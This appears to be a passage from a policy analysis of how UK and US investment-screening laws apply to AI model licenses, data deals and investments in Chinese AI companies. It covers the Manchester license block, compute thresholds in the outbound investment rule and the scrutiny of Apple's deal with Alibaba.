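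A single minister makes the decisions. Louise Haigh, the minister for the Cabinet Office, took over the role in July 2026, according to White & Case's *UK FDI* (2026). She can call in a deal for a full assessment if she reasonably suspects that it may put national security at risk. After the assessment, she can clear the deal, attach conditions or block it. These powers cover acquirers from any country, including Britain.

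### Gaining control of an asset

Under the Act, an asset can be land, movable property, or "ideas, information or techniques which have industrial, commercial or other economic value". The Act's examples of the last kind include source code, algorithms, databases, software and trade secrets. Model weights are not among them, but they almost certainly qualify because they are valuable information and probably software as well. Unlike the American law, the British law doesn't require an asset to be attached to a business.

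The law covers an intangible asset only if someone uses it in connection with activities in Britain or to supply goods or services to people there. The owner doesn't have to be British, so an American model with British customers would satisfy the wording.

"Control" also has a much wider meaning in the British Act than in CFIUS law, where it means the power to decide important matters for a business. Under the Act, a person gains control of an asset by acquiring a right that makes them able "to use the asset, or use it to a greater extent" than before. Using an asset includes exploiting, altering or destroying it. A licensee gains control in this sense even if the owner can license the same asset to competitors.

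The government confirms this reading in its guidance for universities, *National Security and Investment Act*, which covers both exclusive and non-exclusive licenses. In one example, a company joins a British research project with an option to take a non-exclusive license to whatever the project produces. If the company takes up the option, it gains control of an asset, and the government can call in the deal. In another, a collaboration agreement gives a company commercial rights to intellectual property that doesn't exist yet. The government may be able to call in that agreement too, as a planned acquisition.

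The Act exempts individuals who acquire an asset mainly for purposes outside their work, unless the asset is land or on certain export control lists. Someone who installs a chatbot app at home therefore doesn't gain control of it under the Act. Businesses have no similar exemption. S. 2098 would have spared ordinary customers, but under the British Act a law firm that buys a word-processing license gains control of a qualifying asset. Parliament relied on the minister's judgment to keep such deals out of review, since she can call in a deal only if she reasonably suspects a risk.

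### Why nobody has to report a license

Some company deals require government approval in advance. If a company does specified work in one of 17 sensitive areas, a buyer must notify the government before its shares or votes in the company pass 25, 50 or 75 percent, or before it gains enough votes to pass or block resolutions. The government considers these areas, which include AI, defense, energy and quantum technologies, more likely to raise security risks. A deal completed without approval is legally void, and the buyer may face civil or criminal penalties.

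No such duty applies to assets. The Act doesn't give a reason, but the main one is probably its broad definition of control. If asset deals in sensitive areas needed approval, a hospital's contract for image-recognition software could be void until an official cleared it, and many of the firms affected would never have heard of the law. By making notice voluntary, Britain avoided the flood of cases that Padilla had predicted for CFIUS. The government also said in the policy statement that the Act requires that it expected to call in asset deals much less often than company deals.

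The Act lets ministers change this by regulation, without a new statute. They could require notice of deals over assets "of a specified description", which could be the weights of advanced models. The description would have to cover the important models without covering every business that uses AI, and the government has had trouble with that in its rules for company deals.

Parties to a license do have a reason to notify. The government can't reopen a deal it has cleared unless someone gave it false or misleading information. If nobody notifies, the minister can call in the deal up to five years after it happens, but only within six months of learning about it. After accepting a notice, officials have 30 working days to clear the deal or call it in. A full assessment takes up to 30 more working days, with a possible extension of 45.

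Voluntary notice works less well when the parties expect a refusal. Officials watch the market for deals that nobody has notified, but they are much more likely to notice a takeover than a license, because a purchase of shares in a British company usually leaves a public record and a license can stay private.

Export controls apply separately, so a company with an export license for its technology may still face a call-in, and a company whose deal the minister has cleared may still need an export license. The British guidance treats this overlap as normal, whereas in the United States the President must find that other laws are inadequate before he blocks a deal.

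### The University of Manchester's license

The first deal that the government blocked under the Act was a license. BEIS's *Publication of notice of final order* (2022), issued on July 20 by the business department then in charge of the Act, stopped the University of Manchester from licensing camera technology to Beijing Infinite Vision Technology. The technology, called SCAMP-5 and SCAMP-7, puts a small processor at each pixel of an image sensor, so the chip can pick out edges or follow a moving object without sending every full image to a separate computer. This is useful in robots and drones.

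The university's agreement let the Chinese company use the intellectual property to develop, test, manufacture and sell products, but the university did not sell the patents, a laboratory or a company. BEIS treated the grant of the license as the trigger event under the Act's section on the use of assets. The Act uses that term for a gain of control that the minister can review. Treasury's armored vehicle example shows that CFIUS could not have reviewed the same license.

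BEIS said that the technology had dual-use (civilian and military) applications, that it could help someone build "defence or technological capabilities" that might threaten Britain, and that the risk would arise when the intellectual property passed to the company. It did not mention any military customer or any link between the company and the Chinese state. BEIS based the Manchester order on what a hostile user could do with the technology, whereas an American president would have needed credible evidence about the foreign party.

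The university had asked the government to consider the license, and it accepted the decision. The parties had already entered into the agreement, but the request came early enough for BEIS to prevent the acquisition from going ahead. In AMD's Chinese joint ventures, by contrast, the American government acted after the partner had the processor designs. The Manchester case is weaker evidence that the Act can catch a license when the parties don't report it. A public university that depends on government research money has good reason to ask first, but a startup that needs the license fee to pay its staff may be less willing to do so.

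Universities took the order seriously because they earn money by licensing their research. In *University IP licensing deal blocked by UK government*, the patent firm Potter Clarkson advised them to review how they assess risks and when they notify the government. Besides the Manchester order, the UK Government's *Notices of final orders under the National Security and Investment Act 2021* lists one over University of Southampton assets that went to Voyis Imaging, an underwater imaging company. It also lists one over the rights that Emirates Telecommunications, a shareholder in the British phone company Vodafone, gained through a "Strategic Relationship Agreement" with Vodafone.

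### The record in 2025-26

The government received 1,324 notifications between April 2025 and March 2026, up from 1,143 the year before, according to a summary by the law firm Clifford Chance, *NSIA Annual Report 2025-26* (2026). Of these, 1,135 were mandatory, 147 were voluntary, and 42 were requests to validate company deals that had gone ahead without the required approval. The government called in 60 deals, including six that nobody had notified. That year it cleared 44 called-in deals, the parties withdrew from four, and nine ended in final orders, according to Travers Smith's *NSI Act Annual Report 2026* (2026). Eight of the orders let the deal proceed with conditions, and one blocked it.

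Clifford Chance doesn't give a separate figure for assets or licenses, but the parties notified the government of at most 147 stand-alone asset deals, the total number of voluntary notices. A license on its own never requires notice, so it can't be among the mandatory filings. The voluntary notices also include company deals outside the 17 areas or below the ownership thresholds. Even 147 would be few in an economy where businesses sign software and patent licenses every day.

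Asset deals make up a larger share of the blocks. The one block of 2025-26 concerned tangible and intangible assets of Versarien, a British maker of graphene, a very thin and strong form of carbon. According to Paul, Weiss' *UK National Security and Investment Act* (2026), a joint venture could have passed dual-use graphene assets to a Chinese company, and the government was concerned about know-how and intellectual property. This closely resembles the arrangement Cornyn described to the Senate in 2018. In *Under Burnham, Investment Screening Remains Hard to Predict*, a commentary for the London defense institute RUSI, Dan Spacie counts one block in each of the last two years, none in the year before, and five in 2022-23. At least two of those seven, Manchester and Versarien, were asset deals with Chinese acquirers.

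Deals that officials find themselves also seem more likely to end in an order than notified ones. Clifford Chance traces only five of the nine orders to notified acquisitions, although 54 of the 60 call-ins came from notifications. The numbers are small, and some orders may have followed call-ins from the previous year. The pattern is still worrying for licenses, because officials are especially likely to miss them.

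AI has not been a major source of intervention. Officials called in deals associated with every one of the 17 sensitive areas except synthetic biology, so at least one involved AI, but Clifford Chance does not say how many. It also does not list AI among the areas involved in the nine final orders. Five of those orders involved advanced materials and three involved data infrastructure, with some counted under more than one area.

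A review can take a long time even when the government allows the deal. Among the called-in deals that ended in an order, the median time from notification to order was 122 working days, or nearly six months. A license for an AI model could lose much of its value in that time.

### An AI definition that covered too many companies

*The National Security and Investment Act 2021 (Notifiable Acquisition)* (2021), the regulations that describe the 17 areas, defines AI for the purpose of deciding which company deals need approval. AI means "technology enabling the programming or training of a device or software" to perceive its environment through data, interpret the data with automated processing "designed to approximate cognitive abilities", and make recommendations, predictions or decisions, all to achieve a specific objective. Cognitive abilities include reasoning, perception, learning, planning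 and communication. The definition arguably covers chess programs and spam filters.

The regulations then limit the AI area to companies that do research into AI, or that are "developing or producing goods, software or technology that use artificial intelligence", for at least one of three purposes: identifying or tracking objects, people or events; advanced robotics; and cyber security.

The word "use" brought in companies that aren't AI developers in the ordinary sense. For example, a supermarket chain might license an image-recognition system and have its own programmers connect it to the cameras at its tills to detect theft. The regulations' general definitions widen the scope further, because "development" includes "integration design" and "production" includes integration and testing. The chain has arguably produced software that uses AI to identify events. An investor buying 30 percent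 of the chain would then need approval, even though the chain did not create the AI and can't sell it.

The penalty for getting this wrong made the problem worse, because failing to give a required notice makes the purchase void, while an unnecessary notice costs some fees and takes about two months. A careful lawyer would therefore notify in a doubtful case.

The same definition could be too narrow for the most capable models. A company that trains a general-purpose language model might argue that it isn't working specifically on tracking, robotics or cyber security. That argument would probably fail today, because general models can describe what is in a photograph and find security flaws in code. But the rules would cover the company because of these side abilities, and the model's size or general power would not directly matter.

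### What the government decided in March 2026

In July 2025 the government proposed a new definition that would exclude companies that only use off-the-shelf AI in their internal processes. It would add the development of systems that create or improve AI capabilities, speed up computation or are not available to consumers. Of the 41 responses to the consultation, 25 commented on AI, and some respondents thought the new definition was still too broad. They asked the government to exclude users of licensed systems, ignore minor technical changes, and limit the rules on testing to sensitive work such as safety and security tests of the most advanced models. Some wanted a compute threshold.

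The UK government replied on March 12, 2026, in its *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations*. It promised to exclude "use of non-consumer AI systems for routine business activities", "use of licensed third-party AI systems", and certain modifications and tests that companies carry out during ordinary AI deployment. The rules on development would cover only companies that "create or modify the AI systems themselves". The supermarket chain would probably no longer be covered. Clifford Chance's *Reforms to the UK's National Security and Investment screening regime* calls the change a significant improvement on both the existing definition and the 2025 draft.

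The next dispute is likely to be over the word "modify". A company that trains an open-weight model further on its own customer-service records has modified an AI system, though most people would see this as routine deployment. Removing a model's safety limits can take a similar amount of work and is a far more serious change. The government has said that it will exclude "certain" modifications, so the effect depends on how it writes that exception.

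The changes the government promised did not include a compute threshold like those in the American rules on investing in Chinese AI. A threshold would make the law's scope clear to companies and would exclude the supermarket. But it would also exclude small systems with obvious military uses that the 2021 definition covers, such as software that tracks people from a drone. The Manchester technology was sensitive even though it did not involve a large training run.

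None of this was law by late September 2026. The change needs secondary legislation, meaning regulations that ministers put before Parliament, and Spacie still described it that way on September 28. Until new regulations take effect, the 2021 definition applies. The reform may not reduce the number of notifications much. According to Taylor Wessing (2026), a law firm, the government's estimate for the whole package, which also adds the water industry, ranged from about 35 more notifications a year to about 10 fewer.

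The exclusion for licensed AI concerns who must report the purchase of a company. If an investor buys a firm that runs on someone else's licensed model, the model alone will no longer make the purchase notifiable. The firm's license for the model is a separate deal over an asset, and the minister can still call it in. The definition has some influence on licenses, because under the guidance officials are more likely to take an interest in assets connected with the 17 areas, but narrowing it would not reduce the minister's power over licenses.

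### The four sample deals under British law

If the American company in the four sample deals were British, the Act would cover three of them and possibly the fourth.

The weights license is most like the Manchester case. The developer gives a foreign cloud company the right to use an asset. The minister could block the license or attach conditions, such as security rules for the data centers that hold the model. She would have to act before the developer sent the weights, because it would be hard to verify that the company had obeyed a later order to delete them.

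The Act also easily covers the data deal, since its list of examples includes databases. A British hospital group that licenses its medical images to a Chinese developer gives the developer control of an asset, and the Act doesn't require an equity stake as CFIUS does. If a foreign company hired a British startup's team and licensed its model, as Microsoft did with Inflection, the hiring might not count, but the license would, even if it were non-exclusive.

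The Act technically covers the open-weight app, but this makes little practical sense. The British company is the acquirer, because it gains the right to use a Chinese model when it downloads the weights under their license. The Act doesn't exempt British acquirers, so the minister could call in the download if she suspected a risk. Spacie includes dependency that affects critical infrastructure among the harms the government tries to prevent, so she might call in the download of a Chinese model for a power network's control software. But each company's download is a separate acquisition, so an order against one company would leave everyone else free to use the same model.

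It is unclear whether the Act covers hosted access. The foreign customer has a contractual right to send requests to the model, and in ordinary language it uses the model. The Act requires only a right "in relation to" an asset that enables the person to use it, and in one of the guidance's examples, a research center gains control of a partner's software once the center can use it. The developer's lawyers would answer that the customer buys a service and never uses the weights, since the developer runs them on its own machines and can cut the customer off. If the minister successfully argued that hosted access counts as use, every business with a chatbot subscription would have gained control of a qualifying asset, though she could call in only the few subscriptions she suspected of creating a risk.

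## American limits on investing in Chinese AI

A second US program screens American investment abroad. The outbound investment rule, in force since January 2, 2025, bars Americans from investing in some Chinese technology companies and requires them to notify the Treasury when they invest in certain others. Unlike the CFIUS regulations, it covers AI by name and uses numerical tests to determine which AI developers fall under it. A license on its own is still not covered, though Congress has given the Treasury a way to include licenses.

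### From emergency order to statute

President Biden created the program by executive order on August 9, 2023. Export controls already applied to American goods and technology going to China, but they did not cover investors who sent only money. The Treasury Department's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) traces the order to a concern about the "intangible benefits" that often come with American investments and help companies succeed. A venture capital firm, for example, may help a start-up recruit managers, meet customers and attract other investors. The money itself was probably not the main worry, since Chinese start-ups can often raise it at home.

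Treasury carried out the order through *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies*, the regulations it published in November 2024 and that are now in force. They cover semiconductors, quantum technology and AI in China, including Hong Kong and Macau. The order rested on a declared national emergency that the President had to extend every year. On December 18, 2025, Congress gave the program a permanent basis in the COINS Act, which also added supercomputing and hypersonic systems, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound.

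The Act extends the program to Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro. The law firm Steptoe expects this to make little practical difference, because American sanctions already restrict business with those countries (*COINS Act Codifies and Expands Outbound Investment Rules*).

Treasury proposed new regulations on October 22, 2026, and is taking comments until December 7. The Act requires Treasury to finish them by March 13, 2027. The proposal is not retroactive, and the 2024 regulations apply in the meantime, according to the law firm Wiley in *Treasury's Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026).

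### Investors apply the rule themselves

This program, often called "reverse CFIUS", has no committee that examines deals before they close. An American investor has to work out whether the target has the necessary ties to a listed country, what technology it develops, and whether the regulations ban the investment or only require notice of it. The investor files any required notice no later than 30 days after the deal closes, so Treasury learns about a lawful investment when the Chinese company already has the money.

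An investor who is unsure can ask Treasury for its view in confidence. The Act's text, in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 8521* (2025), makes that view "non-binding", so it gives none of the protection that companies get when CFIUS clears a deal. The closest thing to approval is an exemption for an activity in the national interest, and Treasury must tell Congress within five business days of granting one.

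An investor is liable only for a deal made "knowingly", but the Act defines knowledge broadly. It includes being aware of a high probability that a fact is true, or having reason to know it. An investor who avoids asking a start-up about its military customers may therefore still be liable. In an enforcement action, Treasury has the burden of proof. It can order an investor to sell a banned stake and impose civil penalties up to the limit in the emergency economic powers law, which in 2025 was about $378,000 or twice the value of the deal, whichever was greater.

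Treasury has announced one penalty so far. In April 2025 a Chinese fund controlled by Amidi, the American parent of the start-up investor Plug and Play, invested about $92,478 in Noematrix, a Shanghai company that develops AI for robots. Amidi's control of the fund meant it had to report the deal, but it did not. Treasury fined it $200,000, more than twice the size of the investment, according to *Treasury Issues First Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program, Fining Amidi $200,000* (2026). The fine did not depend on any harm from the investment. Treasury imposed it in July 2026 but did not announce it until October 7, according to Simpson Thacher's *Treasury Announces First Enforcement Penalty*.

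### Where a license stands

The Act applies to American dealings with a "covered foreign person". This includes a company that has its main place of business in a listed country, one that such a country or its companies control, and one in which they own at least half. The Act's definitions, in Counsel Stack's *50 U.S.C. § 4589*, list these types of covered transaction:

- buying shares in such a company, or an interest that could become shares;
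- lending it money in return for a share of its profits, the right to appoint directors, or similar rights that lenders don't usually get;
- converting a debt or other interest into shares;
- entering a joint venture, anywhere in the world, with a party from a listed country, if the venture will work on a listed technology;
- acquiring, leasing or developing operations, land or other assets in a listed country, if this will create a covered company or bring a local party into a listed technology;
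- knowingly directing a foreign person to make a deal of any of these kinds;
- taking a passive stake in a foreign investment fund that will probably invest in the listed technologies there;
- any other transaction that Treasury adds by regulation because it contributes to a listed country's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities.

The outbound rule does not list licenses among the transactions it covers. If an American developer licensed its model weights to a Chinese cloud company for fees and received no shares, the provisions on shares and loans would not apply. The provision on assets does not naturally describe sending a file to a company that already runs its own data centers. It would apply more easily if the developer also built a data center in China and used it to bring a local company into AI work. The outbound rule would therefore not prevent the license,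 though export controls might.

A license is most likely to come under the rule through a joint venture. AMD's 2016 processor licenses went to ventures it had set up with a Chinese partner. A similar arrangement for AI today would probably be a covered transaction, and locating the venture in Singapore would not change that.

The rule also leaves out most licenses in which an American company pays to use a Chinese model. A $50 million license fee would do much more for a Chinese developer's finances than a $60,000 purchase of its shares, but only the purchase can fall under the rule. If the American company instead lends the developer money against future license fees and gets a share of the profits, the loan may be a covered transaction. The data deal may also be covered if the American supplier accepts shares in the Chinese developer as payment.

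Hosted access and a download of open-weight models involve no stake, loan or venture, so they are further still from the list.

One phrase in the Act's exemptions could seem to bring licenses under the Act. The Act exempts "a transaction secondary to a covered national security transaction", including bank lending, payment processing and contractual arrangements, but not contracts "for technology transfer or technical knowledge transfer". A license of model weights, or a promise to teach a partner's engineers how to train a model, would be such a contract.

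A license that loses an exemption, however, is a covered transaction only if it fits one of the listed types. Losing the exemption matters mainly when the license accompanies a deal that does fit. If an American firm bought ten percent of a Chinese developer and also licensed a training method to it, the firm could not describe the license as an exempt side contract. Treasury might then treat the purchase and the license as one deal when deciding what the firm had to report or undo, though the Act does not spell this out.

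Congress seems to have chosen the phrase with some care. When Treasury first asked for comments on the program in August 2023, it listed activities it did not expect to cover, including intellectual property licensing. The Act exempts several other activities on that list, such as prime brokerage and global custody, but not licensing, and the words about technology transfer are new. The most likely explanation is that Congress did not want to cover technology contracts itself but did not want to exempt them either.

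The last item on the list of transactions lets Treasury add certain AI licenses without a new statute, after consulting the relevant congressional committees and taking public comments. A license that gave a Chinese surveillance company a powerful model would easily meet the condition about military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities. The condition would be much harder to meet for an ordinary cancer drug, which may be one reason the lawmakers who want Treasury to review drug licenses have introduced bills to require those reviews.

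A company that challenged such a regulation would have a reasonable argument, because the Act's main provisions are about investments and courts often read a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the specific items before it. Treasury would answer that Congress wrote "any other transaction" and deliberately withheld the exemption from technology contracts. Treasury again left ordinary licenses out of its October proposal, so the proposal does not test the question.

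### What counts as AI under the current rule

The 2024 regulations define an AI system as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. Software or hardware that runs even partly on such a system also counts. Like the British definition, this would cover much ordinary software, but the regulations narrow it by testing what the system is for and how much computation was used to train it. WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules* (2026) contrasts this approach, under which investors need only notify Treasury of some AI investments, with the simpler ban that Treasury now proposes.

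| Test | Investment banned | Notice required |
|---|---|---|
| Military, government intelligence or mass surveillance use | The system is exclusively for such a use, or the developer intends it for one | The system's design allows for such a use, but neither condition for a ban applies |
| Other sensitive uses | No separate ban | Cyber security, digital forensics, penetration testing or control of robots |
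| Computing operations in training | More than 10^25, or more than 10^24 if the data are mainly biological sequences | More than 10^23 |

The ban covers any AI system that meets at least one of the tests. It therefore covers a small program for choosing bombing targets, however little training it needed, and a large chatbot, even if nobody intends a military use. The middle row matters because a company can appear there without using an unusual amount of computation, as Noematrix's work on robots shows.

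The compute thresholds have practical advantages. Investors do not have to judge how capable a model is, which experts can disagree about, and the thresholds exclude the many small companies that use AI for harmless purposes. The threshold for banning an investment is one-tenth of the threshold in the export rule on model weights that the Biden administration issued in January 2025. An American fund could therefore be barred from investing in a Chinese developer whose models were trained with far less compute than those covered by the export rule.

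### Working out which side of the line a model is on

A rough formula gives the number of operations in training a language model:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers a model learns, mostly its weights, and a token is a word or part of a word. When a model processes a token, it does about one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, or two operations. In training, the computer then works backward to find how each parameter should change, which takes roughly four more operations per parameter.

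Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 9 × 10^24, operations. This is 90 times the threshold for notice but just under the threshold for a ban, so an American could invest in the developer and report the investment afterward, as long as none of the use tests led to a ban. If the developer used 17 trillion tokens instead, the model would be almost equally capable, but the total would be about 1.02 × 10^25 operations and the investment would be illegal.

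A model's design can make a larger difference. Many recent models have a "mixture of experts" design, which uses only some of the parameters for each token, and only those count in the calculation. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that its V3 model of December 2024 had 671 billion parameters but used about 37 billion for each token, and that it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the formula, the main training run took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, about a third of the threshold for the ban. If the model had used all its parameters for every token, the same run would have taken about 6 × 10^25. V3 was competitive with leading American models of 2024 on many tests, but its training computation alone would not have made an investment in DeepSeek illegal.

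### How developers get more capability from less training

A fixed computation threshold also becomes less strict over time, as developers find methods that need less computation. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of language-model performance had been halving about every eight months. If that rate held, developers in October 2026 could match a model that took 10^25 operations in October 2024 using about 1.25 × 10^24 operations.

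Distillation lowers the count further, because a small model can pick up much of a large model's ability without repeating its training. Suppose the 100-billion-parameter model writes a trillion tokens of worked solutions, and a start-up trains a 10-billion-parameter model on them. The start-up's training takes 6 × 10^22 operations, which is too few even to require notice. Writing the solutions takes another 2 × 10^23. If the count included that work, the start-up would have to consider the notice threshold, but the total would still be far below the threshold for a ban. The start-up could also have obtained the solutions by paying for hosted access to an American model. A large part of its model's ability would then come from training that an American company had paid for.

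Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further for a particular purpose, raises a similar problem. Training the 100-billion-parameter model on ten billion more tokens would take 6 × 10^21 operations, about 1/1,500 of its original training. That could be enough to make the model much better at finding security flaws, or to remove its safety limits. A start-up that counts only its own fine-tuning would be far below every threshold. If it has to include the original training, it needs a figure that the first developer may never have published, in which case an investor would have to guess. The current regulations exclude companies that only adapt someone else's model for their own internal, noncommercial use, unless that use is military or otherwise sensitive.

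Developers can also improve a model's answers after training by letting it do more computation on each problem. A quick answer of 500 tokens takes the 100-billion-parameter model about 10^14 operations. If it works through 50,000 tokens of reasoning first, it uses about 100 times as many and may solve problems it would otherwise get wrong, but its training total is still 9 × 10^24 operations. The developer can then distill the best solutions into the next model. A compute threshold measures none of this, so two models on the same side of it can differ widely in what they can do for a user with enough chips.

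The use tests deal with some of these cases. The ban would still apply to an investment in a Chinese company that had distilled its targeting software with little computing power. But those tests depend on what the developer designed the system for or intends to do with it, and an outside investor often has only the developer's word for that. General-purpose models make the problem worse, since the same weights can write advertisements or help plan an attack.

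### Treasury's proposed ban on all AI investments

Treasury's October 2026 proposal would drop the AI thresholds and ban investment in any covered company that develops any kind of AI system. The proposal uses the administration's preferred term, "super intelligence system", which includes ordinary AI. According to Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls*, Treasury concluded that the technology was moving too fast for one benchmark to identify advanced models. Rhodium, a research firm that follows China's economy, reads the definition as covering anything that runs on a model, including software agents, industrial robots, self-driving cars and drones.

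The change would remove most of the reasons to argue about distillation or fine-tuning, because a Chinese start-up with a distilled model would be subject to the same ban as the company that trained the original. The drawback is that the ban would also cover makers of photo-sorting software and warehouse robots. Treasury would also lose some information about a market that it knows mainly through notices, because it would no longer have a category of AI investments that it monitored without banning. *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (Wiseman and Tang, 2026) reports that the rule would apply only to investments of more than $50,000. Amidi's $92,478 investment would probably be illegal under the new rule, because Noematrix develops AI.

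Treasury also wants to make it harder for Chinese companies to escape the rule by moving abroad. It had trouble under the 2024 regulations with Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders that took money from the American firm Benchmark in April 2025 and later moved its headquarters to Singapore. Under the proposal, a company could count as Chinese because of where it does most of its business, or because a Chinese party can direct its management "by contract", even if no Chinese party owns shares in it. An ordinary model license would not make the licensee count as Chinese, since the licensor does not run the licensee's business.

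American executives at foreign companies already must not direct deals that would be illegal for an American. Under the proposal, they would also have to notify Treasury personally when they knowingly direct a deal that is legal but must be reported. Rhodium expects complaints that the rule makes American staff a liability and lets European investors take investments that Americans give up. It thinks Washington will press its trading partners to adopt similar rules, and the Act already tells Treasury to encourage allies to do so.

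A ban this broad is more workable for investments than it would be for licenses. A fund manager can decide to stay out of Chinese AI altogether, but a company that sells software around the world would find it much harder to treat every product containing a model as sensitive. Rhodium asks whether the Commerce Department will follow Treasury and drop compute thresholds from its export controls. If Commerce does, it will need another way to distinguish a frontier model from a spell checker. For a review of licenses, a threshold with known flaws may still be better than a definition that covers nearly everything.

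### A hundred notices and little evidence of effect

Treasury says it received about 100 notifications in roughly the first 21 months of the program, or about five a month for semiconductors and AI together. They came from venture capital firms, asset managers, banks, individual investors and entrepreneurs. That is far fewer than the thousands of cases IBM predicted if CFIUS reviewed licenses. But the comparison favors the outbound rule, because Treasury does not have to decide whether each of these deals may go ahead.

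The number of notices is weak evidence of whether the rule works. It excludes investments that Americans gave up because of the ban, illegal deals, and deals that investors should have reported but did not. Five notices a month could mean that investors have largely left the market, that few of their targets meet the tests, or that many investors have not filed. The Amidi case shows that failure to file is possible, but one penalty is not enough to show how common it is.

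There seems to be no public estimate of how much the rule reduced American investment in Chinese AI. American venture investment in China had already dropped steeply from its 2018 peak before Biden signed the order. China's own regulation of technology companies, a weaker Chinese economy and worse relations between the two governments gave investors other reasons to leave. A fall after January 2025 would have continued that trend, so an estimate would need to compare AI with Chinese sectors that the rule does not cover.

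Americans can also still lawfully invest in some Chinese AI companies, because the Act exempts securities that trade on an exchange or over the counter in any country. Once a developer lists its shares in Hong Kong, as MiniMax did in January 2026, Americans can generally buy them on the market, although buying them privately may be illegal. The exemption makes more sense if the concern is the help that comes with an investment than if it is the money. People who buy shares on an exchange do not usually advise management, but a rising share price makes it easier for the company to raise more money.

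The evidence on know-how is even weaker, because the notices count investments and nobody reports how much an investor taught the company. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China*, members of Congress have been trying since 2016 to address the transfer of American technology and know-how through investments abroad. Craig Singleton, of the Washington think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies, told Wiseman and Tang that capital can speed up military capabilities "just as surely as technology transfer can". The present rule restricts capital but leaves technology transfers that involve no investment to export controls.

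The Act requires Treasury to report to Congress annually, with the first report due by June 2027. Each report must list the notifications and enforcement actions, describe trends and assess the notifications' overall impact. The reports will make it easier to see what Americans still invest in, but they will not by themselves show what Americans would have invested in without the rule, or whether Chinese developers found the same money and advice elsewhere.

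## Apple with Alibaba, and Microsoft with G42

When an AI deal falls outside investment laws, American officials can still question the companies or bargain with them. In 2025 they questioned Apple about its plan to offer Alibaba's Qwen model on iPhones sold in China. In 2024 Microsoft bought a stake in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, on security terms it worked out with the American and Emirati governments.

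### What Apple arranged with Alibaba

Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for Apple's devices, uses Apple's own models and sends some requests to OpenAI's ChatGPT. Apple could not offer this combination in China, where OpenAI does not operate and companies must register generative AI services before launching them. According to Techlicious, these services must also use models and infrastructure from locally licensed companies.

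Apple therefore looked for a Chinese partner. In February 2025 Joe Tsai, Alibaba's chairman, said Apple had talked to several Chinese companies and chosen his. BGR's *Apple Intelligence Will Launch In China With Alibaba's New AI Model* summarizes a Bloomberg report from that month on how the companies planned to divide the work. Apple's own models would still run on the phone, Alibaba would "censor and filter" the output to meet Chinese rules, and Baidu, a Chinese search company, would handle search and questions about what the camera sees. The arrangement would apply only to devices bought in China.

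Apple's arrangement with Alibaba is an integration deal, and it reverses the roles in the sample hosted-access deal. The American company is the customer, a Chinese developer owns the model, and the users are in China. Apple does not have to give Alibaba a model, but it does give Alibaba access to a very large group of customers.

### The objections in Washington

The New York Times reported in May 2025 that the White House and congressional officials had been examining Apple's plan with Alibaba for months. According to GigaLaw's *U.S. Scrutinizing Apple's Plans with Alibaba for AI Tools on iPhone*, they worried that the deal would improve Alibaba's AI, spread censored chatbots and make Apple more subject to Beijing's laws on censorship and data sharing. White House officials and members of the House Select Committee on China asked Apple's executives what data Alibaba would receive and what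 Apple was promising Chinese regulators. The American Bazaar reports that the executives could not answer most of the questions. Defense and intelligence officials separately examined Alibaba's ties to the Communist Party and the Chinese military, according to MacRumors' *Apple's AI Partnership With Alibaba Draws Scrutiny From Washington* (2025).

Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, a senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, called the lack of transparency about the agreement "extremely disturbing". The Decoder's *US officials warn Apple's iPhone AI deal with Alibaba may boost China's* quotes a longer statement in which he called Alibaba a "poster child" for military-civil fusion, Beijing's policy of sharing technology between civilian companies and the armed forces. He feared that Alibaba would use the partnership to collect data and refine its models. Gregory Allen, who directed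 an AI center at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argued more broadly to the Times, in a remark 9to5Mac repeats, that "we just don't want American companies helping Chinese companies run faster".

Allen's argument would apply to almost any business with a Chinese AI company, so its strength depends on how much this deal would help Alibaba. Data from iPhone users would probably help most, because users' questions and their reactions to the answers show a developer where its model fails. Alibaba would also gain users, prestige and presumably income, but it already had a large business in China and many other ways to raise money.

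The censorship objection is a weaker reason to stop the deal, because a buyer in Shanghai who chooses a Huawei phone instead of an iPhone gets a chatbot that follows the same Chinese rules. The deal does make an American company responsible for delivering censored answers, which some members of Congress would oppose whatever the effect on users. Beijing already had a strong hold over Apple, which makes most of its iPhones in China and has kept Chinese customers' cloud data with a local partner since 2018.

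The case for the deal was mainly commercial. Apple's sales in China fell 2.3 percent in the quarter that ended in March 2025, as it lost ground to Huawei and Xiaomi. In *Alibaba shares slide as AI deal with Apple faces U.S. scrutiny* (Yang, 2025), fund manager Vey-Sern Ling said that Apple would eventually need a Chinese AI partner "or its phones will lose competitiveness". He thought walking away would hurt Apple much more than Alibaba. The customers Apple lost would have gone largely to Chinese phone makers, some of which also use Alibaba's models. Blocking the deal could therefore have reduced an American company's sales while leaving Chinese AI developers about as well off.

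### Why officials could question the deal but not review it

CFIUS had no jurisdiction because Alibaba was not acquiring a stake in Apple or any other American business. Any data Alibaba received from iPhone owners would not have changed this.

The outbound investment rule did not cover the deal either, unless the two companies had set up a joint venture to develop AI, because Apple was buying a service and not a stake. If an Apple subsidiary in China trained a large model, the rule's provision on developing operations in a listed country might apply, depending on how much computation the training used and on an exemption for some dealings inside a corporate group. Neither possibility would have given officials a right to approve Apple's contract for Qwen.

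Export controls would apply to anything sensitive that Apple sent Alibaba, such as chip designs. But Qwen was already in China, and connecting it to a phone mostly takes ordinary software and documentation, which American companies can generally share without a license. The Commerce Department could have put Alibaba on the Entity List, but that would have been a drastic response to a dispute over one contract.

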